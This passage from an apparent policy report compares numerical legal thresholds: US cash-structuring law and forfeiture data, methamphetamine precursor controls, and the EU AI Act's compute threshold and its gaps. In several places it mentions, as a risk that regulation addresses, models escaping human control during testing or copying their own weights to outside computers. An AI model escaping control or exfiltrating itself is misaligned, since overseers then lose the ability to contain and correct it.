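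Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty and meant to avoid it. He argued that the statute punished only people who broke it "willfully", and that he had not known structuring was illegal. Appeals courts had uniformly rejected this argument until 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but the Supreme Court accepted it by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the word "willfully" would add nothing if intending to evade the report were enough to convict. She added that structuring was "not inevitably nefarious". The government's reading would criminalise a shopkeeper who brought $9,500 to the bank twice a week because a larger deposit could prompt a tax audit. It would also criminalise people who structured transactions because they feared that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or because they wanted to hide their wealth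 from a former spouse.

Ginsburg compared structuring with lawful ways of avoiding tax. In 1862 Congress taxed cheques of $20 or more at two cents each, and the Court later remarked that a person who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques had done nothing illegal. Blackmun replied that tax law is full of thresholds that people are expected to plan around, whereas somebody who evades a cash report deprives the government of the information the rule exists to collect. This distinction matters for any numerical limit, including one on AI training, because lawmakers may want people to do less of the regulated activity but don't want them to do the same amount in smaller pieces.

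Blackmun also warned that prosecutors would find it difficult or impossible to prove what most defendants knew about the law. Ginsburg thought juries could infer it from a defendant's conduct, as they already did in similar cases. Congress sided with Blackmun and removed the word "willfully" from the offence. Prosecutors must now prove that a person structured transactions, knew that banks must report large ones, and intended to prevent a report. They do not have to prove that the money came from crime or that the person knew structuring was illegal.

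Ratzlaf's victory had protected people only from criminal punishment. As Ginsburg noted, Congress had never required wilfulness for civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner.

### Whose money the government took

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used civil forfeiture heavily in structuring cases. Its agents could seize a bank account after showing a judge probable cause to believe that someone had structured deposits. To keep the money, the government had to show that structuring had more likely than not occurred.

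The IRS has its own official auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) covers seizures from the fiscal years 2012 to 2014. The auditors drew a random sample of 306 investigations from a total of 431. They dropped five that did not qualify and could not establish where the money came from in another 23. The remaining 278 divide as follows:

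| What the auditors found | Investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal source or other illegal activity | 26 | 9% |
| Legal source, with a tax violation | 21 | 8% |
| Legal source, with no offence except the alleged structuring | 231 | 83% |

The money therefore came from a legal source in 252 cases, or 91 per cent. Most of these cases (210) involved businesses, typically ones that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. In the 231 cases with no other offence, the government kept $17.1 million.

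The auditors found no evidence that those owners had committed another crime, but this does not prove that none had. They thought that many of the deposit patterns might indicate tax avoidance, and 39 of the 229 owners whose interviews they read acknowledged wanting to keep their transactions from the government. The sample also covers only cases in which agents seized money, so it cannot show how many money launderers the bank reports helped to catch or how many people they deterred. But it is good evidence of how agents used a power that Congress gave them to fight serious crime.

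Agents chose their cases mainly from patterns of transactions. Of the 235 case documents that TIGTA reviewed, 89 per cent listed transactions of between $9,000 and $10,000. But 29 per cent also listed some above $10,000, so those customers were not consistently avoiding reports. In 37 per cent, the transactions on a single day had added up to more than $10,000 and the bank had filed a report, so the government had received the information that those customers were supposedly concealing.

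Agents usually heard the owner's explanation only after they had seized the money. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable one, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash the business could handle at once. In 43 of these, the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation. Only one of the 252 legal-source cases reached a judge's decision, and the owner won because the government had missed a filing deadline. A defence for harmless defendants, such as the one Bystranowski and Mungan propose for proxy offences, would have done little for owners who settled before they could use it.

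The offence was also convenient to enforce. Some federal prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures followed by negotiated settlements, because these freed staff for other investigations. Agencies that helped with a case could claim part of the proceeds. Of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases between 2012 and 2015, $25.3 million went to state, local and other federal agencies. An offence that is quick to prove and brings in money gives officials a reason to pursue it even when the harm Congress wanted to prevent is absent.

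Richard Weber, who ran criminal investigations at the IRS, replied in the agency's defense that the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money (Accounting Today, *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*). He was right, so agents could follow the statute and still spend most of their effort on people who were not its target.

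Reform began before the audit, in October 2014, when the IRS announced that it would stop pursuing money from legal sources except in exceptional circumstances. The Department of Justice adopted a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations leading to structuring seizures had already fallen from 241 in 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they dropped to 22 in 2015. The IRS later sent about 1,860 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back. In 2019 Congress wrote the restriction into law, limiting IRS seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to hide another crime. Structuring remains an offence whatever the source of the money, but the IRS now needs evidence of the target harm before it can use its harshest civil penalty.

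### Controlling the ingredients of methamphetamine

Chemists use the word "precursor" for an ingredient that becomes part of the final molecule. The usual precursors of methamphetamine are ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also common in cold medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, explain that anyone with a makeshift laboratory can produce methamphetamine, but making its two main ingredients takes a large and complex industrial process. This made the ingredients an attractive target for regulation, because there are few manufacturers to watch.

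Congress extended the controls in stages. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, and Dobkin and colleagues describe what each federal law covered and what it left out:

| Year passed | What the law covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Bulk powder | Tablets |
| 1993 | Tablets with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Ephedrine combined with other medicines |
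| 1996 | Combined products and pseudoephedrine, with a 24-gram limit for retail sales | Blister packs |
| 2000 | The same kinds of product, with a lower limit of 9 grams | Blister packs |

After each law, producers switched to a source it did not cover. By the early 2000s, many American laboratories were using ordinary cold tablets.

### The supply shock of 1995

In mid-1995 the federal government abruptly disrupted the supply of ephedrine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared drug-market, health and crime records from before and after the disruption, mainly for California. They found large effects that soon faded:

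| Measure | Initial change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its original level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Down 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
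| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55 per cent. There was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, although one argument for drug enforcement is that it reduces both.

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the speed and size of the fall make them less likely here, and other researchers reached similar results. Giommoni reviews twelve studies led by the drug researcher James Cunningham, one of which estimated that methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by 48 per cent after the 1995 controls. Another found no change in arrests for marijuana, heroin or cocaine, as one would expect if a shortage of ephedrine caused the fall. The reason the effects faded is less clear, because the market and the law both kept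 changing.

In a passage that Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the initial success to "a highly concentrated input supply market". They doubted the approach would work as well for cocaine and heroin, which have less centralised sources. Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, attributes the recovery to the many ways suppliers can find new manufacturing processes.

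### Limits on cold medicine

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted retail sales of cold medicines containing either ingredient, and a federal law then set national minimum rules. Shops had to keep the products out of customers' reach and limit how much each person bought. Most states required buyers to show identification, and many required shops to record buyers' names in a logbook.

Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare a state that had just introduced limits with others that had not. Their basic equation is

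Y(s,t) = βR(s,t) + α(s) + γ(t) + ε(s,t)

where Y is an outcome, such as the number of laboratories the police discovered in state s in month t. R is 0 before the state's limits took effect and 1 afterwards. The term α captures lasting differences between states, γ captures changes that affected the whole country in a given month, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The effect of the limits is β. This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a national decline in methamphetamine production would show up in γ and not in β.

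The limits reduced the number of laboratories in each state by 36 per cent, or about five a month from an average of 13.9. Most of these laboratories were small, and total production capacity fell by an estimated 26 per cent. But consumption did not change. The share of workers who tested positive for amphetamines stayed the same, with a margin of error of less than a tenth of the usual share. Hospital tests, which gave a less precise estimate, also showed no significant effect. The price did not rise, and purity, if anything, increased slightly.

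The most likely explanation is that users bought methamphetamine from other sources. The US Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that smaller American laboratories made only about 35 per cent of the national supply in 2004, so even a perfectly enforced limit on cold tablets would have missed most of it. Seizures of the drug at the Mexican border rose by 19 per cent between 2004 and 2006, and seizures of laboratories in Mexico rose by 35 per cent.

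Some large pharmacy chains planned to introduce the limits nationwide in the summer of 2005, before many states required them. If they did, the comparison between states would understate the laws' effect. Dobkin and colleagues checked this using only the 22 states that had acted before then, and again found fewer laboratories but no fall in consumption.

The laws still achieved something, because home laboratories catch fire and produce toxic waste. They also burdened shops and everyone who bought the tablets for a cold, but Dobkin and colleagues had not yet measured that burden. Each buyer lost a few minutes, whereas the owners in the structuring cases lost thousands of dollars. A rule that affects millions of harmless people can therefore be easier to justify than one that affects a few hundred, if the burden on each person is much smaller.

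### New producers and new ingredients

Controls on wholesalers worked better than controls on shops. In Cunningham's studies, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by between 35 and 53 per cent after each of the three federal wholesale rules that took effect in 1989, 1995 and 1997. Four federal rules on retail sales had little or no effect on methamphetamine use. After a single Mexican company was closed in 2007 on suspicion of illegally importing pseudoephedrine, treatment admissions fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas. A year later Mexico banned ephedrine and pseudoephedrine for almost every purpose, but Giommoni reports only a 15 per cent fall in Mexican admissions and almost no change in the United States.

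Cunningham's team found that some controls worked for one to three years and others for up to eight, much longer than the 18 months in Dobkin and Nicosia's study. Giommoni admires this research but questions parts of it, including its assumptions about when each rule began to have an effect and its neglect of other explanations for sudden changes. After the 1989 controls, for example, American emergency departments recorded about a third fewer mentions of marijuana, even though producing it requires none of the regulated chemicals. Similar rules also had very different results. Hospital admissions in Canada rose by 20 per cent after controls there in July 2003, and Cunningham's colleagues suggested that sophisticated criminal groups had replaced small producers. That is plausible, but their theory is hard to disprove if they count falling admissions as success and attribute rising ones to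 substitution.

The evidence that manufacturers changed ingredients is more direct, because it comes from the drug's chemical makeup. Methamphetamine molecules come in two mirror-image forms, and users prefer the stronger one, d-methamphetamine. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine produce mainly this form. An alternative ingredient, phenyl-2-propanone, produces equal amounts of both, so manufacturers need an extra step to isolate the stronger one. After Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine imports in 2005, the proportion of American samples containing mainly d-methamphetamine fell by about 40 per cent and weaker types became more common, so the substitution temporarily left users with a less potent drug.

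That advantage did not last. Midgette and Reuter (2024) attribute rising methamphetamine deaths to greater potency, greater availability, and lower purity-adjusted prices. Production had moved to large operations in Mexico, and manufacturers could choose from many substitute ingredients. The controls had removed many small American producers, but the larger ones that replaced them were harder for American regulators to reach.

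### Closing the gaps

When people get around a precursor rule by using a substitute, lawmakers can extend the rule to cover it, which worked for cocaine. The United States began regulating potassium permanganate, which is used to process cocaine, in 1989, but sodium permanganate does the same job. After the government regulated that too, in 2006, cocaine's purity fell by 35 per cent and its price doubled, according to Cunningham's team. With methamphetamine, however, each extension applied to more lawful buyers, eventually including people buying cold medicine.

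Another method is to add small amounts together. Banks combine a customer's cash transactions for the day, and the federal rules on cold medicine set a monthly limit of 9 grams as well as a daily one. This method doesn't require proof of what the customer intended, but it works only if somebody can see all the transactions. A bank customer can wait until the next day to make another transaction, and some methamphetamine producers appear to have bought tablets in neighbouring states that had no limits.

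Congress chose a broader remedy for cash when it made evasion itself a crime. The offence covers every way of splitting a transaction, including new ones, but it requires proof that the person meant to evade the reporting requirement. In 141 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA examined, the owner knew about the reporting form and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000. The other 88 interviews did not establish both facts, although agents had usually seized the money already.

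An evasion offence also does not address true substitution. Someone who deposits $18,000 in two halves is still using a bank, and a court can ask why they split the money. But a methamphetamine producer who replaces cold tablets with another chemical has not evaded the limit on tablets, because the new method does not use them.

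## The European Union's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act is less strict about crossing a numerical threshold than the American laws on cash and cold medicine are. A developer can train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without permission, but it has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and take on extra safety duties. It can argue that those duties should not apply to its model, and it breaks the law only if it neglects them.

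### From compute to systemic risk

The threshold applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. One exception is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, since it can do just one task. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

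The extra duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. A model belongs to this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, so that regulators need not wait for test results, although benchmarks could in principle settle the question. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

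A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. For instance, a company planning to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would expect to use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It should report that figure and explain its calculation. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep counting compute, because any later training of the model adds to the total.

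Developers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and generating private training data, even data they discard. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments does not count.

### Rebutting the presumption

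When submitting its notification, a developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, as it would under the affirmative defence that Bystranowski and Mungan propose for proxy offences. Its evidence can include benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts of them. The European Commission requires arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

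The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. Before rejecting the developer's arguments, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

A provider cannot get an exemption by promising to install good safeguards. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still has the underlying risk, and that somebody has to keep checking whether the safeguards work.

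This rebuttal is easier to make than a defence based on harmlessness, because a developer can show fairly easily that its model performs worse than its rivals but may never be able to prove that it is safe. However, a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Suppose the best models of 2026 can help a novice make a pathogen, and a model released in 2028 has the same ability but is no longer among the most advanced. Its developer would have a good argument that it lacks high-impact capabilities, although it would be as useful to a terrorist as the 2026 models were. The Commission accepts that the standard for high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier.

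### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk group when its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the training compute. The Commission considers autonomy and tool use potentially decisive for models that act as agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision. A weaker model may also qualify if it has very many users.

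If the Commission has designated a model in this way, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold that the developer failed to report, and can fine the developer.

The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out this duty but lists no models, and it is uncertain whether the Commission has yet designated one or accepted a rebuttal. Both powers allow the Commission to correct cases the threshold misclassifies. If it seldom uses them, classification will in practice depend on the compute figure alone.

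### When another company modifies a model

Thousands of companies adapt models that others trained, and most of their changes are small. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cut-off is 10^25 FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cut-off is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the cut-off when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

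The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large. The rule spares small businesses, but it can leave a model with no company responsible for it. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is above 10^25. The second company would not normally have to notify anybody, because it used only 22 per cent as much compute as the first. The first company would not have to either, because it did not make the change.

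### Duties and enforcement

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though some open-source models are exempt from the documentation rules. Above the threshold, that exemption no longer applies, and the provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission counts a model copying its own weights to an outside computer as a serious incident.

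These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

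The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has limited capacity, and its model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Companies can make the office's work easier by following an approved code of practice, because the Commission will then focus on whether they comply with it.

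### Why legislators chose compute

The scientific case for a compute threshold comes from scaling laws, which researchers derived by training models of different sizes and measuring how well they predicted text. A simple version is

L(C) = E + kC^(−α)

where L is the model's average prediction error, C is training compute, and E is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The constants k and α come from fitting the curve to experiments. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would cut the removable error by about 11 per cent. The improvement is modest but predictable, so developers can estimate it before they spend the money.

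Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the main policy defence of such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They explain that models with lower prediction error tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more damage if somebody misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, which makes a failure more harmful.

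Compute is also practical to regulate, since developers can estimate it in advance and cloud companies can check it without seeing a developer's code. Costs rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler argue that developers cannot easily evade the threshold, because using less compute generally produces a less capable and therefore less risky model. This holds only while the training method stays the same.

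Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would therefore use it as an initial filter to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results, rather than the FLOP count, should then determine which safeguards a model needs. In principle, they prefer other measures, such as capability tests, but a regulator cannot apply those early enough to choose which models to examine.

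The AI Act mostly follows this design. Developers whose models cross its threshold must assess and reduce risks, but the Act does not prescribe the same safeguards for every model. It departs from Heim and Koessler's advice by counting fine-tuning as well as the main training run. They thought this unnecessary because fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14 per cent in the language models they knew of. The European choice looks better now that much of the progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, which takes place after the main run.

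### The case against compute

In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere disputes the links from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Cohere builds language models, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but much of the paper's evidence comes from independent research. Developers can improve a model without more training compute by removing duplicate or poor-quality text from its data, letting it use tools or inventing a better architecture. Some experiments have found tasks on which models get worse as training compute rises.

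Cohere also lists small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-3 beats Falcon, which has 180 billion. This is better evidence against counting parameters than against counting compute, because training a small model on enough text can take a lot of compute. Among the examples in the Commission's guidelines, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10^22.

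The link from capability to risk is harder to defend. How much harm a model does depends on who uses it, what data it learned from and how carefully its developer made it safe, and a FLOP count measures none of these. Cohere points out that doctors use low birth weight as a warning sign because good evidence connects it with poor health. No comparable evidence exists for 10^25 FLOP. Scaling laws describe prediction error, and a regulator cannot tell from a smooth fall in that error when a model will first be able to help make a weapon.

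Cohere's criticism is stronger against using compute to measure danger than against using it to decide whom to question. Heim and Koessler accept the first point, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether focusing on models above the threshold draws regulators' attention away from more immediate harms below it. Cohere was also concerned that no existing model was likely to reach the thresholds, but by the end of 2024 about 20 models appeared to have passed 10^25 FLOP.

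Later research has made the link between training compute and capability look weaker. In *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of this work, the University of Chester computer scientist Samar Ansari argues that capability increasingly depends on what happens after training: how long a model reasons about each question, what software and tools surround it, and whether engineers can compress it to run on an ordinary computer. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Two models with the same FLOP count can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Larger training runs may still produce better models, however, and Ansari still considers thresholds necessary as a first screen.

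### How many models the threshold will catch

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because companies keep buying more and better chips. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how fast the number will grow. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023.

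| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 103 to 306 | 165 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 | 81 |

The AI Act may cover fewer models than these totals, because developers may never offer some of them in the EU and others may only generate images or video. It may also cover more, because the forecast leaves out companies that modify existing models and the database behind it includes only notable models. The method also assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute between large and small models as they did before 2024.

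Even at the low end of the forecast, the threshold would be a poor guide to which models are the most advanced. The largest training run in Kumar and Manning's data for 2023 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the European threshold. If the largest run grew fourfold each year, it would be about 5,000 times the threshold by 2028. The Act would then presume that a model trained with about one five-thousandth of the largest model's compute was among the most capable in the world.

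This is less serious than it would be under a ban, because the rule is a rebuttable presumption. A developer of an outdated model can ask for an exemption, and an unnecessary report costs little. But testing and security cost more, and the Commission has to read what it receives. At the median forecast, the evaluation unit would have more than four models for each of its 36 members.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. An internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave low priority to new criteria for systemic risk, which could have made the law less dependent on compute. By April, tens of models were about to cross the threshold, and experts and EU governments had urged an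 update, but the Commission had not committed to one, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

One proposal is to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. That would only halve the number of models above the threshold in 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. A threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the number steadier. One that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer would have to know how much compute its rivals had used, and a dangerous model would no longer be covered once someone trained a much larger one.

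### Dangerous systems below the threshold

Heim and Koessler, however, see better training methods as a reason to lower thresholds over time, because a given ability will take less compute to produce. Suppose that a certain dangerous ability required 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and that the requirement halves every year. By 2027 a developer could produce it with 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold. They also give two reasons to raise thresholds. More small companies will cross a fixed threshold, and regulators may learn that the models just above it are fairly safe. No single threshold can address both concerns, because raising it exempts harmless models from supervision but also exempts some dangerous ones.

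Reinforcement learning widens the gap between the FLOP count and a model's ability. The Commission counts the compute that directly updates the model, but excludes the compute used to train a reward model, a separate system that scores the model's answers. More importantly, some operations improve a model far more than others. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

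The rules also apply only to models that a provider places on the EU market. This includes internal use if it is essential to a service for customers or affects people's rights. A model that a company keeps purely for research may fall outside the rules, even though it can escape during testing.

Some harmful systems need hardly any compute. A program that scores welfare claimants for fraud can run on an office computer, and if it is wrong, a family may lose its income. A program that flags people for police investigation can be just as simple. Neither would come near 10^25 FLOP, and lowering the threshold far enough to cover them would also cover most other software.

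The AI Act deals with such systems through separate rules on high-risk uses, which apply regardless of compute. The threshold was never meant to prevent these harms, so missing them is not a design flaw. However, according to the National Law Review, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, including those on law enforcement, from August 2026 to December 2027, while the duties for general-purpose models remain on schedule. This gives some support to Cohere's worry about priorities, although certain practices, such as social scoring, are already illegal.

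### Four ways under the line

Developers can also reduce the training compute they have to report without giving up much capability. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four ways of doing so. Each is an ordinary engineering technique that companies may use simply to save money:

- **Fine-tuning.** A developer takes an existing model below the threshold and trains it further, rather than training a larger one from the beginning.
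- **Reuse.** A new model learns from an older one. In distillation, the most familiar form, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher".
- **Expansion.** A developer enlarges a trained model and continues from there, keeping what the smaller version has learned.
- **Inference.** The developer trains a smaller model but lets it use more compute on each question, for instance by reasoning for longer or making many attempts.

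Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines, which have since dealt with some of the problems they identified. Part of their paper concerns an American order that required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. The US government revoked that order in January 2025.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Remedy proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos | Treatment in the 2025 guidelines |
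|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2% better performance once it uses 14.4% of the original compute | Count it when it exceeds 15% of the original compute (for the American order) | Counts the provider's own fine-tuning; another company normally becomes responsible above one-third |
| Reuse | Saves up to about 10 times the training compute | Allow for that saving when applying the threshold | Excludes the compute that trained the teacher; counts the compute used to generate private training data |
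| Expansion | Saves 20% to 76% of training compute | Count the expansion and allow for the saving | Counts the compute behind the starting weights, without adjusting for the saving |
| Inference | 100 to 1,000 times more per question saves about 100 times the training compute | Take inference compute into account | Does not count the compute used to answer questions |

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and programming, a model trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute could perform as well if it used 100,000 to a million times more compute on each question. They caution that researchers did not design the underlying experiments to measure these savings.

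Adding up the compute from all stages of training is like a bank adding up a customer's deposits for the day, and it works well against fine-tuning. Distillation is harder to deal with because the student's total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which may be far more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could include that compute, but then a small student of a very large teacher would cross the threshold even if it had learned very little.

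Adjusting the total for estimated savings would create a different problem, because a developer could not tell in advance whether it would exceed the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to expand an earlier model. If expansion saved 20 per cent of the compute, training from the beginning would have taken 6.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If it saved 76 per cent, the figure would be about 2.1 × 10^25, well above it. The threshold would therefore lose much of the certainty that makes it attractive.

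Inference is a true substitute for training, as other chemicals were for cold tablets, so regulators can't deal with it by counting training compute more accurately. The extra compute needed for each answer does limit its use. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, and makes up the difference by using 10^17 FLOP on each answer instead of 10^14. After about a billion answers, the extra inference compute would cancel the saving in training. A popular chatbot would therefore use more compute overall, but a small group that wanted help with a single weapon would use far less, and such cases worry regulators most.

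Counting inference compute would also be difficult, because a developer knows how much compute it used in training, but its customers may decide how long the finished model works on a problem. Ansari examined 20 ways of supervising models in use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial service. None was adequate against a determined state running its own model. Regulators might also have to monitor individual users' questions, which would intrude on privacy far more than requiring a report on a training run.

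### Who checks the number

Developers calculate their own compute. The guidelines let them use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error. This tolerance is reasonable for a forecast and hardly matters for the largest models, which are far above the threshold. It matters more for models close to the threshold, whose developers have the strongest reason to choose a low estimate.

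Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report, or to detect unreported training runs. Cloud companies' billing records could show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But a single provider's records would not reveal training on a developer's own machines, or a run split among several providers.

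To check what companies tell it, the Commission can demand documents and examine models directly. Its AI Office also runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer who worked on a training run would know roughly how many chips it used, so a false report is risky for a large company with many employees. But an outsider would find it hard to detect a false report from the finished model alone.

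## California, New York and Illinois: compute combined with company size

California, New York and Illinois set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP for frontier AI, ten times the European figure, and a revenue threshold for developers. The main duties apply only to companies that meet both. None of the three laws lets officials extend their rules to a model below the compute threshold, as the European Commission can.

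### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

The three laws grew out of SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Newsom vetoed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to Global Relay's *Newsom vetoes historic California AI safety bill*, it also covered modified versions of those models if the extra training used 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters involving mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The Attorney General could have sued a developer for damages if it failed to take that care and a disaster followed.

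*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that legislators added a $100 million cost test to California's SB 1047 during its passage because computing gets cheaper and a fixed FLOP count would eventually cover ordinary models. Performing 10^26 operations in 30 days takes about 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost $144 million, and SB 1047 would have covered the model. At $1, the same run would cost $72 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

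Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions but did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

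OpenAI's o1-mini supported the point about small models. OpenAI had introduced it earlier that month as a much smaller version of o1, a new model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047, although it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming. The complaint about high-risk settings is weaker, because rules based on settings, like rules on uses, do little about terrorists or models that escape during testing.

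### Compute as a first filter

Newsom had agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and asked three academics to lead a group that would advise on what to do instead. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sort the possible thresholds into four kinds. Each has a drawback:

| What the threshold measures | Example | Main drawback |
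|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Small companies can build influential models |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Ignores how people will obtain and use the model |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Known only after training, and the test may be unreliable |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Known only after release |

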